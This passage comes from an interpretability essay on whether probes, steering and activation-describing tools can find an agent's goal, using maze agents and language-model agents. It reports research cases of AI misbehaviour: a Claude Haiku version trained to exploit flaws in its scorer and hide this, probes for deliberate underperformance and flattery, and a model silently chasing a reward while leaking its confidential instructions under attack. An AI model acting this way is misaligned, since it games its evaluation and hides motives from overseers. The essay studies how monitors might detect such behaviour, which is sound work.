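The corner network poses the opposite problem. Its goal does give the probe varying labels, because the top-right corner's place in the image depends on the maze's size. But Colognese and Jozdien could decode the corner's position from every network they tested, including the cheese network and the untrained one. The maze's outline shows where the corner is, so any network that preserves the outline also preserves the corner's position. A high probe score for the corner therefore doesn't distinguish a mouse that goes there from one that doesn't.

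### Goals between beliefs and actions

A goal can also consist in what an agent does with its beliefs. Imagine a mouse that plans by predicting where each possible route would take it and then giving each predicted position m the value

V = −(|mₓ − cₓ| + |m_y − c_y|),

where c is the cheese's position. It chooses the route with the highest value. Let the cheese be at (2, 9) and a gem at (9, 2), and suppose one route ends at (2, 8) and another at (9, 3). Their values are −1 and −13, so the mouse takes the first. If we rewire V to read the gem's position instead of the cheese's, the values swap and it takes the second.

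The rewiring leaves the activations for the mouse, cheese and gem unchanged, along with the scores of any location probes. It changes only which of those activations V reads. An overseer who could find V inside the network could feed it different positions and see which gets the highest value, but the network may not have a separate component like V. The Craftax agent's behaviour changed when a researcher replaced a small share of its weights, which is at least consistent with goals that lie in the weights.

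Goal misgeneralisation in the 5×5 network seems to arise partly between the representation of location and the choice of action. The researcher who found the "go up" and "go right" channels in the network's last convolutional layer summed each chann's activations over all positions. The table covers 25×25 mazes in which the mouse was at the decision square and the sum for one "go right" channel was above 30.

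| | Cheese in the top-right 5×5 squares | Cheese elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese is to the right | 98% | 33% |
| Corner is to the right | 2% | 67% |
| Mouse goes right | 98% | 98% |

In mazes like those from training, a high sum looks like a reliable sign that the cheese is to the right, and a probe with that label would do very well. In the other mazes, that label would be wrong two times out of three, whereas "the mouse will go right" remains correct 98% of the time. The channel is therefore better described as representing an upcoming move than a target.

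The researcher also set a "go up" channel to zero in 1,000 15×15 mazes with the cheese in the bottom-right corner, where going up is rarely useful. The mouse then found the cheese in 52% of the mazes, up from 40%. The channel evidently influences the mouse's moves, and it hinders the mouse when the cheese is in an unfamiliar place. But this doesn't show what activates the channel on the way to the corner, or whether any earlier layer represents the corner as a target.

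The researcher guessed that the mouse first learned to go to the corner and only later to the cheese, and that training ended before the first habit disappeared. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* makes this more plausible. Its agents trained to reach one object and then, in many cases, a second. After the second stage, they still favoured features of the first object, even features that the second lacked.

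In Heist, another Procgen game, the target changes within an episode because the agent has to collect keys on its way to a gem. A 2026 study of an agent that collects the keys in order found no channels dedicated to particular targets. Instead, negative activations gated the network's signals by location. The next key might then appear only as a location that the network doesn't suppress, in which case someone looking for a "blue key" channel would find nothing.

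### A choice between two objects

To separate a goal from a belief about location, we need situations in which the locations stay the same and the agent's target differs. Mazes with two objects are a natural starting point. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* placed 108 agents in mazes with every possible pair of 24 objects, for 100 episodes per pair, and recorded which object each agent reached first. It then gave each object a score for each agent and modelled the agent's choices as

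P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(score_B − score_A)).

Scores fitted to some of the pairs predicted the preferred object in 89.73% of the remaining pairs. The agents' preferences were therefore fairly consistent, although training had never rewarded the agents for choosing consistently between unfamiliar objects.

However, a strong preference leaves little variation in the labels used to train a probe. If the scores differ by 3, the agent picks the same object 95% of the time. With equal scores the labels vary more, but small differences in the layout may then decide the choice. An observation baseline could predict that choice, just as four distances often predicted the 5×5 network's choice.

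Showing that network the same maze twice doesn't help either, because it has no memory and the same image always produces the same activations. If it reaches the cheese once and the gem the next time, the outcomes differ only because its actions are sampled randomly, which no probe could predict from the first image.

We therefore need a mouse with memory. Suppose a light at the start of each episode indicates whether cheese or a gem will earn the reward, then goes out. The mouse walks to a fork with three branches of equal length. One branch contains the cheese, one contains the gem and one is empty, with all six arrangements equally frequent. We label each episode with the object the mouse reaches first. We record its activations at the fork, before it turns, and keep pairs of episodes that look identical at that moment but end at different objects.

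As with the pairs suggested for Craftax, an observation baseline can't beat 50% here. The cheese's location doesn't help a probe, because it is the same in both episodes of a pair. The next move alone doesn't help either, since turning right leads to the cheese as often as to the gem. A linear probe can't combine the location and the move to work out the object, much like the arrow and lamp in the earlier example.

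A probe might still succeed by reading the mouse's memory of the light instead of its choice. We can check this using the episodes where the mouse makes a mistake. If it goes to the wrong object in 200 of 4,000 episodes, a probe that reads only the light will be right 95% of the time overall but wrong in all 200. A probe that reads the choice should get many of those 200 right.

For the intervention, we subtract the average activations of the cheese-bound episodes from those of the gem-bound ones. Because the layouts match, the locations cancel out. We add the difference to the activations of a cheese-bound mouse without changing the image, then check that probes for the two locations still give the true positions. In earlier work, Bush and colleagues edited the Sokoban agent's activations and made it carry out a worse plan on an unchanged board. But both routes were ways to finish the same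 level, so the edits changed how the agent reached its goal, not the goal itself.

The empty branch is necessary because with only two branches, a mouse that now seeks the gem and a mouse that now places the cheese on the other side would make the same turn. With three, the possible effects of an edit come apart:

| What the edit changes | Cheese left, gem right | Cheese right, gem left | Cheese left, gem ahead |
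|---|---|---|---|
| Target, from cheese to gem | right | left | ahead |
| Believed location of the cheese, to "ahead" | ahead | ahead | ahead |
| Next move, to "right" | right | right | right |

If the mouse follows the gem across all the arrangements, and does so far more often than after random edits of the same size, this is good evidence that the edited activations represent its target. If it goes to the same place regardless of what is there, we have probably edited a belief about location. The edit could instead have changed its next move, which we can test by starting the mouse from different squares. If the edit changed either a location belief or the next move, the probe's label, "the object it will reach", would be accurate but would misdescribe what the edit changed.

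If the probe predicts the choice but the edit doesn't change it, the result is as inconclusive as in the earlier tests. If the probe scores only 50%, the mouse may not have decided yet.

Even the most favourable result would not show whether the edited activations mean "go to the gem" or, in a mouse whose fixed goal is to earn the reward, "the gem is rewarded this time". The mouse would make the same turn at the fork in either case. To find out which is right, we could teach the mouse a second signal that cancels the reward for the gem, and show it that signal after the edit. If the mouse still goes to the gem, the edit probably changed its target. If it turns to the cheese, the edit probably changed its belief about what is rewarded. Its goal would then still be to earn the reward, which is as constant, and as hard to probe, as the thermostat's 20 degrees.

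## Do goal probes work on language-model agents?

The mouse learned its goal from rewards, and that goal stayed fixed after training. A language-model agent usually gets its goal as a written instruction, so the same network can look for cheese in one episode and a gem in the next. A probe can therefore be trained on labels that vary with the goal, which isn't possible when the goal is fixed. But the goal is also in the text the network has just read, so a probe may succeed by picking up traces of that text.

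### A grid made of text

Arghal and colleagues studied GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight language model from OpenAI. They wrote each grid with one token (the unit in which a language model reads text) per cell, using # for a wall, an underscore for open floor, A for the agent and G for the goal. They instructed the model to reach G in as few steps as possible. At each step, the model saw the whole grid, wrote some reasoning and answered with one of four directions. They ran the agent ten times on each of 300 grids, which ranged in size from 7×7 to 15×15 and in layout from empty rooms to mazes without loops.

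About 87% of its moves were optimal. In empty grids all of them were, but in the mazes only two-thirds were.

The useless key that distracted this model in an earlier example distracted it more when picking it up didn't lengthen the route. In grids with two equally short routes, one of them with a key on it, the agent picked up the key in 67.3% of runs. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model learned to associate keys with progress in games. The prompt may be a simpler cause, because it explained how keys work and stressed that the agent must pick one up before it can open a door.

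### A blurred map

To find out what the model represents, the researchers recorded activations at the last three tokens before the reasoning and at the matching three after it. These tokens are formatting markers, so any information about the grid must have reached them from earlier tokens. The researchers joined each list of 2,880 activations, h, to the coordinates of one cell and trained a classifier to predict the cell's contents:

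(h, x, y) → agent, goal, wall, open or padding.

Padding fills the smaller grids out to 15×15. Asking about every cell in turn produces a map.

At layer 15, before reasoning, a linear probe classified 39.1% of cells correctly on 11×11 grids. A non-linear probe with one hidden layer of 1,024 units reached 75.7% on the same grids and about 70% on other sizes. It found the goal's cell 83–99% of the time, but its precision was low because it also labelled nearby cells as the goal. The most goal-like cell on each map was less than two squares from the real goal on average, even on 15×15 grids. Always guessing the centre would be off by about 6.5 squares if goals were equally likely on all 169 inner cells, so the markers do carry information about where the goal is.

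The overall accuracy is less informative. In the example grids, the outer ring is all wall. A rule that labels the ring "wall" and everything else "open" would get 119 of the 121 cells right in an empty 11×11 grid without using any activations. Arghal and colleagues do not report how accurate a probe is when given only the coordinates.

After the model reasoned, the map's accuracy fell from 75% to 60%. The researchers suggest that reasoning shifts the activations from encoding the grid's layout towards encoding the next move.

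### Does the model encode the map non-linearly?

Arghal and colleagues infer from the gap between the two probes that it does. But their linear probe could hardly have succeeded, however the model stored the map. Its score for "goal" minus its score for "open" has the form

s = u · h + ax + by + c.

For any three neighbouring cells in a row, the middle cell's score is exactly the average of the other two, so it can't be higher than both. If the probe scores "goal" above "open" at the goal's cell, it must do the same for every cell on at least one side, up to the edge of the grid. The activations add the same amount, u · h, to every cell's score, so they can shift the boundary between "goal" and "open" but can't rotate it or close it around a cell.

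Now suppose that the layer holds the goal's column g as a plain number, which a linear regression could read perfectly. A score that peaks at the goal needs a term such as

−(x − g)² = −x² + 2xg − g²,

and this contains the product of x and g. A probe with a hidden layer can approximate the product, while a linear probe on joined coordinates has no term that multiplies the two. The non-linear probe would therefore win even if the encoding were perfectly linear.

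With five classes, the linear probe could confine the goal class to a small triangle by assigning the cells beyond its three sides to three other classes, such as wall, open and padding, but it would then misclassify many of those cells.

The appendix contains a fairer comparison, in which the researchers trained both kinds of probe to predict the number of steps to the goal, a task that involves no queried cell. The large gap between the linear and non-linear probes disappeared. The linear probe had a higher R², at 0.42 before reasoning and 0.47 after it, against 0.40 and 0.36 for the non-linear probe. The non-linear probe had a slightly lower average error, at 3.16 steps before reasoning and 2.67 after it, against 3.40 and 3.13 for the linear probe.

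*Model Internals Speak Volumes* (Dimofte, Bau and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with two of the same authors, reused the joined coordinates but acknowledges that a linear probe "cannot condition its reading on the queried cell". Dimofte, Bau and colleagues also trained linear and non-linear probes on activations from the model's reasoning to predict whether the goal was to the left or right of the agent. At layer 17 of GPT-OSS-20B, the linear probe was correct 81.4% of the time at random tokens and 90.7% at tokens selected for a strong link to direction words, compared with 86.0% and 93.7% for the non-linear probe. At least some information about the goal is therefore linearly readable, although the goal's side also correlates with the next move.

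Earlier work on small transformers avoided the limitation altogether. Ivanitskiy, Spies and colleagues (2023), in *Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers*, trained networks on mazes written as lists of connections between cells. They then fitted a separate linear probe p for each position and direction:

h · p(x, y, direction) > 0.5 means "wall".

The coordinates determine which weights the probe uses, so the probe doesn't need to model interactions between the coordinates and the activations. A 6×6 maze needs 144 such probes per layer. The probes could reconstruct a maze's walls from a single token's second-layer activations.

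Even so, 16% of the network's paths in new mazes broke the maze's rules, for example by going through a wall, although 99.2% ended at the target. The probes were meant to detect walls, not the target, but the same design would suit GPT-OSS-20B. One could train a linear probe for each cell, or just two regressions for the goal's column and row.

### Do the agent's moves follow the decoded map?

A decoded map that reproduces the model's errors would be more useful to an overseer than an accurate one. If the agent moves the wrong way because it represents the goal in the wrong place, its move should look sensible on such a map. Arghal and colleagues therefore computed the best moves on each decoded map and compared them with the agent's moves.

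On average, 82.5% of the agent's moves were optimal on the decoded map, compared with 87% on the real grid. The decoded map is therefore a worse overall account of the agent's behaviour than the real grid.

Of the agent's moves that were wrong in the real grid, 57.9% were right on the decoded map. The researchers take this as a sign that many failures come from a faulty internal picture, not from a lack of goal-directedness. But the figure needs a baseline, because two of the four moves usually bring the agent closer to its goal in open space. A map with the goal in a random place would therefore make a wrong move look right about half the time. The share was 88.4% in nearly empty grids, where the agent made few mistakes, but 37.4% in mazes, where it made many. Moving the decoded goal by the same distance in a random direction would show how much of the agreement is due to chance.

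### Plans before and after reasoning

A second decoder, a small transformer rather than a linear probe, predicted the agent's next ten moves from the three markers. It predicted all ten at once so that it could not use its earlier guesses to work out later moves. The table shows how often it got the first move right.

| Decoder | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| One layer | 45.5% | 50.6% |
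| Two layers | 41.5% | 66.5% |
| Uniform guessing | 25% | 25% |

The two-layer decoder predicted the first five moves together more accurately with activations from before the reasoning, but it was right only 7.3% of the time, compared with 0.1% for guessing. This fits the idea that reasoning strengthens the representation of the next move and weakens that of the longer plan.

The researchers varied the decoder's size to check whether it was solving the grid on its own. They argue that if it were, a larger decoder would have done consistently better, and a four-layer one did not. But with only 3,000 training runs, the four-layer decoder may have overfitted. Uniform guessing is also a weak baseline, because an agent crossing a room often repeats its last move.

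The 66.5% after reasoning is surprisingly low, since the model's answer is nearly certain by then. One explanation is that the markers don't need to encode the answer, because the model can attend to its reasoning when it writes its move, and the decision may already be stated there.

### Patching one layer or all of them

Arghal and colleagues ran preliminary patching tests on 7×7 grids. They paired each grid with a version in which they had moved the agent or the goal far enough to change the best action, and kept only pairs that the model solved correctly. They then copied activations from one run to the other at the whole grid, the changed cells, the marker before the reasoning, or the marker after it.

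Patching a single layer (7, 15 or 23) never changed the model's move in 456 attempts. Patching all layers at once changed it, but only at the grid's tokens or the token just before the answer. In a control where both versions called for the same move, the move stayed the same in all 144 attempts, so patching did not simply disrupt the model.

The successful patches don't show where the network represents the goal. In a transformer, information about the grid reaches later tokens only through the activations at the grid's tokens, so replacing those activations in every layer is almost the same as replacing the grid in the prompt. Patching every layer at the token before the answer replaces the activations from which the network computes that answer.

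The failed patches are more informative because they include those to the markers at layer 15, where the researchers decoded the map. The researchers infer that the model spreads this information over many layers. The model may also not use the copy at the markers, since it can attend to the grid at any time. It could also have copied its decision from the original reasoning, if that stayed in place during patching. The researchers don't specify whether they regenerated the reasoning.

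None of the patches targeted a direction that a probe had found, so the study leaves open whether the policy uses the map. The researchers varied the layer, grid size and decoder capacity, but they did not report controls with random labels or an untrained network. They also did not probe for the key, which would have been an ideal distractor because it was useless but sometimes attracted the agent.

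### When the goal is in the text

In these grids, a few lines of code could find the letter G in the prompt every time, so the observation baseline is perfect and no probe on the activations can beat it.

Prompts in ordinary language often contain words that reveal the answer, even though no single letter does. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* tested probes for deliberate underperformance, flattery and bias in language models. Removing tokens that gave the behaviour away, such as the system prompt or the written reasoning, lowered AUROC by 8 to 38 points. The researchers also trained models to behave in these ways without mentioning it. On one such model, the probes for underperformance scored 0.51, barely above the 0.5 expected by chance, compared with 0.89 in the unfiltered tests.

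*The Illusion of Intent* reports a steeper fall for probes that detect malicious intent in agents, from an AUROC of 1.0 to below 0.10 after telltale words were removed. A score that far below chance means the probe ranked the benign example above the malicious one in almost every pair, so it was still responding to something in the text. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* reports a similar weakness in probes for whether a model recognises that it is being tested: they responded mostly to the prompt's format.

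A model may still represent its goal even if the score falls after filtering. A transformer can attend back to its instructions, so it may represent the goal only at the instruction tokens. This makes it harder to explain the result for models that never mention the behaviour, although training may have put the tendency in their weights, where a probe on activations would miss it.

The matched episodes proposed for the mouse with memory would need changes to work on a language model. A language model computes its activations from the text, so two episodes with identical text up to some token have identical activations at that token. The episodes therefore have to differ in wording, but in a way that a simple reader can't exploit. For example, "fetch the key and leave the gem" and "fetch the gem and leave the key" contain the same words. *The Illusion of Intent* includes a similar test, with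 harmless and malicious prompts that share their vocabulary.

### Reading the next action

Much recent work on agents probes for the model's next action, which is easier to label than its goal. A common example is a tool call, in which the model runs a search or some code instead of replying directly. *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026) reports that linear probes can predict whether a model will call a tool before it writes any reasoning. In *I've Decided to Leak* (2025), a linear probe predicted whether a model would reveal its confidential instructions, with an AUROC above 0.90 even for new instructions and new attacks.

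The request alone may predict a tool call, because a question about today's weather calls for a search. Changing the activations and observing the effect is therefore more convincing than predicting the call with a probe. *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (2026) describes a single vector that triggers tool calls when added to the activations and suppresses them when subtracted. *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (2026) also reports reversing the decision by steering.

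The best-controlled of these tests concerns which tool the model chooses. In *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026), adding a steering vector switched the call to a chosen tool in 56–78% of held-out tool pairs across eight models. Steering worked less reliably on real software interfaces. The vector might only have made the tool's name more likely, so the researchers compared it with a vector that did just that. The steering vector switched more calls than the comparison vector in the middle layers of the three models they examined closely.

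This is good evidence that the model uses the information to choose a tool, but a tool call is a means to an end. An agent might run the same search to answer a question or to get around a restriction, and a probe for "search" would give the same reading in both cases.

### Putting activations into words

A probe can only detect what it was trained to detect. Several newer tools instead translate activations into words, so an overseer wouldn't need to know in advance which goals to look for.

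The simplest is the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. It estimates how a small change in one layer would affect the final layer, averaged over many texts, and uses this to find the words the model is likely to write. Dimofte and colleagues tested whether it could identify the direction an agent would choose if they cut its reasoning short. At tokens where direction words were prominent in the lens, picking the most prominent of the four directions was right 26.6% of the time for GPT-OSS-20B and 33.2% for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, compared with 25% for guessing. Linear probes on the same activations scored 80.0% and about 50%, respectively. The lens indicated where in the reasoning a direction was readable, but was only slightly better than guessing at identifying which direction it was.

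Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) describe an improved version in *Circuits Updates*, the J++ lens, which more reliably reveals the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning. They present their results as preliminary.

Activation oracles are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. In an informal test in *Activation Oracles* (2025), an oracle flagged two of three factual errors in a model's answer, but asking the model itself worked about as well. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) points out that an oracle can reconstruct the nearby text from the activations and answer from that, which is another case of textual leakage. In a test on safety tasks in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026), about half of the free-text answers were too generic to check. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) documents concepts that oracles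 missed but linear probes could still identify.

Anthropic's natural language autoencoders need no questions. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train one language model to describe an activation vector h in a few short paragraphs z, and a second to rebuild the vector from that description alone. Training minimises the average of

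‖h − R(z)‖²,

where R(z) is the rebuilt vector. The trained systems recover 60–80% of the variance in the activations.

The researchers report that the method's descriptions contain false claims about the text at a substantial rate, which longer training did not reduce. For example, a description might name a historical source that the text never mentions. Claims are more reliable when they concern general themes rather than details, or when they recur at neighbouring tokens. But the researchers could check only claims about the text, because there is no comparable record of the model's goals.

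The researchers tested some descriptions by editing them. In one test, the system prompt of Claude Opus 4.6 contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, and the user asked for an odd one. The model almost always gave an even number without mentioning the reward, although the reward appeared in the descriptions. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in a description, rebuilt activations from both versions, and steered the model with the difference. This produced more odd answers than steering with a random vector. The edit seems to have changed the model's belief about what earns the reward, and the model may have been trying to earn it all along. The behaviour was fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

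These tools have come closest to reading a fixed objective in an audit of a version of Claude Haiku 3.5. Others had trained this version to exploit supposed flaws in the system that scores its answers, and to hide this. An auditing agent given descriptions of the model's activations could identify the hidden motive without access to the training data, which earlier tools had not reliably made possible. However, the describing model started as a copy of the audited model, so the information about the motive may have come from its own weights rather than the activations. Giving it activations from a version of Haiku without the hidden motive would show whether its descriptions depended on the activations.

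Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that Anthropic is still investing in monitors that read activations because newer models solve more problems without writing down their reasoning, so reading what they write reveals less. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that using natural language autoencoders this way would take a lot of compute. An autoencoder writes about 500 tokens for each activation vector it describes, so covering every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens is impractical. A linear probe needs only a weighted sum for each vector.
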